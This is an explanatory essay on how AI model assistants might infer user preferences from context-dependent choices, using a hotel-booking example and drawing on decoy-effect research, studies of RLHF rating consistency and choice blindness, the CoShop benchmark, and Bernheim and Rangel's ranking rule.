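Suppose an assistant offers a user hotel A ($220, 5 minutes from the meeting) and hotel B ($140, 35 minutes), and the user books B. On the next trip it offers the same two hotels plus hotel D ($240, 10 minutes), and the user picks A. A context-dependent model can estimate how much D contributed to the change, but it can't determine whether the assistant should now treat the user as preferring A or B.

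Researchers disagree about which version to act on because they disagree about what a preference is. The user may have had a stable preference all along, and adding D distorted their choice. They may have learned something from the longer menu. Or they may have had no preference between A and B until they saw a menu and formed one.

### If the menu only adds error

This user will stay at A or B, and listing D changes neither the room nor the journey. Carlson and Bond accept that a preference can depend on the environment, as when people want a cold drink on a hot day, but think it should not depend on irrelevant context, such as the other options in the set. An assistant that follows this principle would estimate the stable preference and discard the effect of D. For the group of users in the earlier example, it would value a minute at $2.67, not the $3.52 their picks implied when D was on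 the list.

This approach also gives some protection against manipulation by whoever writes the menu. If a company adds a decoy to sell more rooms at A, the extra bookings don't change what the assistant recommends later.

*The Synthesis of Preference* accepts that people often construct preferences, but argues that many real-world preferences are stable and that laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much people make up on the spot. The weak decoy effect among frequent wine buyers is consistent with this. However, Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, point out that a constructed preference can also be stable. Consistent choices therefore don't prove that the preference existed before the first choice.

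It is also unclear what the corrected estimate measures after the assistant discards the effect of D, because the estimate still depends on context. A list of only A and B is a menu too, and each hotel may affect how the user sees the other's price and distance.

### If the menu teaches the user something

A user who sees D may learn that hotels near the meeting cost as much as $240, and sensibly decide that $220 is reasonable. Their later choice would then be better informed than the earlier one, and an assistant that corrected for D would ignore what they had learned.

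McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, propose that researchers ask whether a change in people's choices between menus matches a change in their beliefs, rather than whether people choose the same way from every menu.

In one experiment, students set salaries for two programmers. One had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language. The other had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered more if it was the one with better grades, while students who saw both offered more to the experienced one. The groups also gave different estimates of how many programs a typical applicant had written. When the researchers gave these estimates to other students, who each judged a single candidate, the same reversal appeared, so the beliefs alone were enough to produce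 it.

Prelec and others tested attraction and compromise effects in a similar way in 1997. They used what people had inferred about the market from each menu to predict their choices a week later. The actual effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but the inferences accounted for most of them.

This supports acting on the later choice only if the user learned something true from the menu. McKenzie and colleagues warn that even people who reason perfectly draw wrong conclusions when the options they see are unrepresentative. If most hotels near the meeting cost $150 and the assistant happened to list two expensive ones, the user was better informed before they saw D. The researchers suggest stating the relevant facts openly. An assistant could give the usual price of a nearby hotel and see whether the user still wants A.

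### If there was no preference before the choice

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences best fits the third umpire's view, especially for complex and unfamiliar choices.

Much of that evidence comes from gambles. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered these two:

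| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

People chose the safer and the riskier gamble about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, 87% of those who had chosen the safer gamble priced the riskier one higher. If people had a fixed ranking of the gambles, both methods should produce the same order. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

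Economists tried to eliminate these reversals with higher stakes and clearer instructions, and mostly failed. Two later studies succeeded by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It isn't clear whether people in those markets discovered a preference they already had or built a consistent one to avoid losing money.

If the user had no preference between A and B, the assistant has no true value of a minute to recover. Slovic quotes colleagues who compare the people who write such questions to architects, not archaeologists, because their job is to help someone build a preference they can defend.

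The user did bring some preferences to the choice. They presumably prefer A to D on any menu and would turn down either hotel at $2,000 a night, but they may lack an exact exchange rate between money and time. *Values and preferences*, a review article, argues that the dispute depends partly on what "constructed" means. If it means only that context affects a preference, then all preferences are constructed, but something could still have existed beforehand.

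### How settled are the judgments that train chatbots?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people's ratings and picks often don't reflect opinions they hold, though developers who use RLHF assume they do. They distinguish constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from considerations that matter to them, from "non-attitudes", which are answers people give because they have to say something. The latter term comes from research on political surveys, where people asked the same question months apart sometimes gave almost unrelated answers.

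In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people almost nothing to have an opinion about. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

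In about 20% of the near-identical pairs that the same person had rated, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases where the prompt and answer were exactly the same. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as careless reading, and only 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings and depend on the researchers' judgment about which topics people can have opinions on.

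In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful different requests are, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistencies didn't simply cancel out. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But the consistent raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent, which could explain part of the difference in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

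Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different answers need different treatment, so adding more kinds of noise to the choice model isn't enough. If someone picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts, that may be a weak preference worth learning from. But if the answer is a non-attitude, there is no preference to learn, however carefully the model accounts for noise.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their picks. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. After a swap, one person who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star praised the rejected answer as "specific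 and accurate" despite its factual errors.

The explanation page showed only one answer, so people may have forgotten a choice they had made for good reasons. The experiment shows that people are bad at checking a record of their preferences, not that they have no preferences. So when an assistant asks, "You prefer hotels near your meetings, right?", the user might agree even if the record is wrong. A mistaken record can also become partly true, since Wu cites experiments in which false feedback about people's choices changed which faces they later preferred and how they intended to vote.

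### Helping users work out what they want

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that agents should help people form preferences instead of only asking about them. Someone buying hiking boots can't say what lug depth they want if they have never heard of it, or don't know that it affects which terrain they can walk on safely. A question is enough for a feature like price, but people need to see examples for other features and need an explanation for technical ones.

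The researchers tested this idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater and considered ten of its features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. But the researchers counted any typed answer as a preference, so these figures may include some non-attitudes.

Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a test in which an AI agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five products. The agent succeeds only if the shopper picks the correct product, one that a real customer had bought or rated highly. The shopper judges the products only by the features it has formed preferences about so far.

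None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of the shopper's preferences in advance, but 27.6% when it had to work them out in conversation. The models asked many questions but didn't explain technical features without being asked. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of example products with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better.

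Each simulated shopper in CoShop has a correct product from the start and only has to learn which of its features matter, even though Saracay and colleagues write about constructing preferences. CoShop therefore supports the idea that information improves choices, but it can't show what an agent should do when no correct answer exists. An agent that explains lug depth to a real shopper and never mentions weight may make the shopper care about lug depth only because the agent brought it up.

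### Ranking only what the choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't depend on what a preference is. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. For the user who booked B from the short list and A from the long one, the rule gives these results so far:

- **A and B:** no ranking, because the user has chosen each of them when the other was available.
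- **A and D:** A ranks above D, because the user has never chosen D when A was available.
- **B and D:** B ranks above D, for the same reason.

The assistant learns only that it shouldn't book D, and still has no ranking of A and B.

Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps because filling them would mean overruling the user. Ranking A above B would require treating the user's booking of B as a mistake. They prove that their rule ranks the most options of any rule that never overrules a choice in this way.

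The rule also never ranks options in a circle, because people do choose something from the options they are offered. If the rule put A above B, B above C and C above A, a user offered all three could never choose any of them, since each would rank below another.

A practical weakness is that one careless click can erase a ranking. A user who mistakenly picks D on 4% of trips when A is available has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 50 such trips. The softmax rule gives every option on a menu some chance of being picked, so with enough picks no option would rank above another. An assistant would have to filter out ordinary slips before applying the ranking rule.

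For example, suppose the assistant has established that a user reliably acts as if a minute is worth $2.67 without a decoy and $3.52 with one. It is now considering a flight that saves three hours:

| Extra cost of the faster flight | Cost per minute saved | Choice at $2.67 | Choice at $3.52 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $2.22 | Faster | Faster | Faster flight first |
| $600 | $3.33 | Slower | Faster | None |
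| $700 | $3.89 | Slower | Slower | Slower flight first |

The assistant needs to decide which value is right only if the extra cost is between about $480 and $634. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this kind of gap shrinks as context has less effect, until their rule gives nearly the same answers as ordinary economics.

They also let a system exclude choices someone made without understanding the options. If the log shows that hotel A never appeared on the screen when the user booked B, the assistant can ignore that booking, and A then ranks above B.

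Other ways to break the tie are less convincing. Following the majority of the user's choices fails if the assistant controls the menus, because it could create a majority for A by showing D more often. Trusting only choices between two options can produce cycles, where the user picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Asking the user which of their past choices to follow adds another choice, and their answer may also depend on how the assistant asks. Bernheim and Rangel therefore see no compelling reason, based on choices alone, to give that answer priority. An assistant may still have a good practical reason to ask, since it needs the user's permission more than proof of what they prefer.

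### Tonight's booking and a note in memory

Suppose the user sees A, B and D and clicks A for tonight. The assistant should book A whichever account of preferences is right. If the user learned something true from seeing D, A is the better-informed choice. If the user had no earlier preference, the click is the only evidence the assistant has. If D distorted a stable preference for B, a decoy as strong as the one in the earlier example costs the user at most about $26, which is a weak reason to ignore a direct instruction.

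Which version the system acts on matters much more if the assistant saves a note such as "values a minute at $3.52" and uses it for years. If D only added error, every later decision starts from a figure that is about a third too high. If D taught the user what hotels cost in one city, the lesson may not apply in another. If the user formed the preference on the spot, the note describes a lasting trait that they may not have. A record that they picked A from a list of A, B and D would be accurate in all three cases, and the assistant could reinterpret it later.

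It is uncertain how long such a preference lasts. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, had 181 students make six choices between laptops with more memory and laptops with faster processors. About half of them saw decoys that favored more memory. These students picked the laptop with more memory 59% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. After a five-minute word puzzle, everyone chose from three laptops without a decoy. Students who had seen decoys picked the one with the most memory 18% of the time, compared with 6% for the rest.

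So some of the effect outlasted the decoys for at least five minutes. Shen and Liu cite other studies of constructed preferences, some in which they lasted for years and others in which they faded within minutes. They also cite an experiment by Amir and Levav in which choosing from menus with decoys left people less certain about what they wanted.

Simon et al. (2008) question whether it would be good for constructed preferences to last, because a preference formed in one decision would then restrict many later ones. An assistant that remembers a preference can restrict later choices in the same way, even after the user's own preference has faded. If the note leads the assistant to list only nearby hotels, the user's next bookings will seem to confirm it. Letting users review their notes may not be enough, since most people in Wu's experiment accepted a false record of a choice they had just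 made. Showing the original menu beside the note would help users see what they were choosing between.
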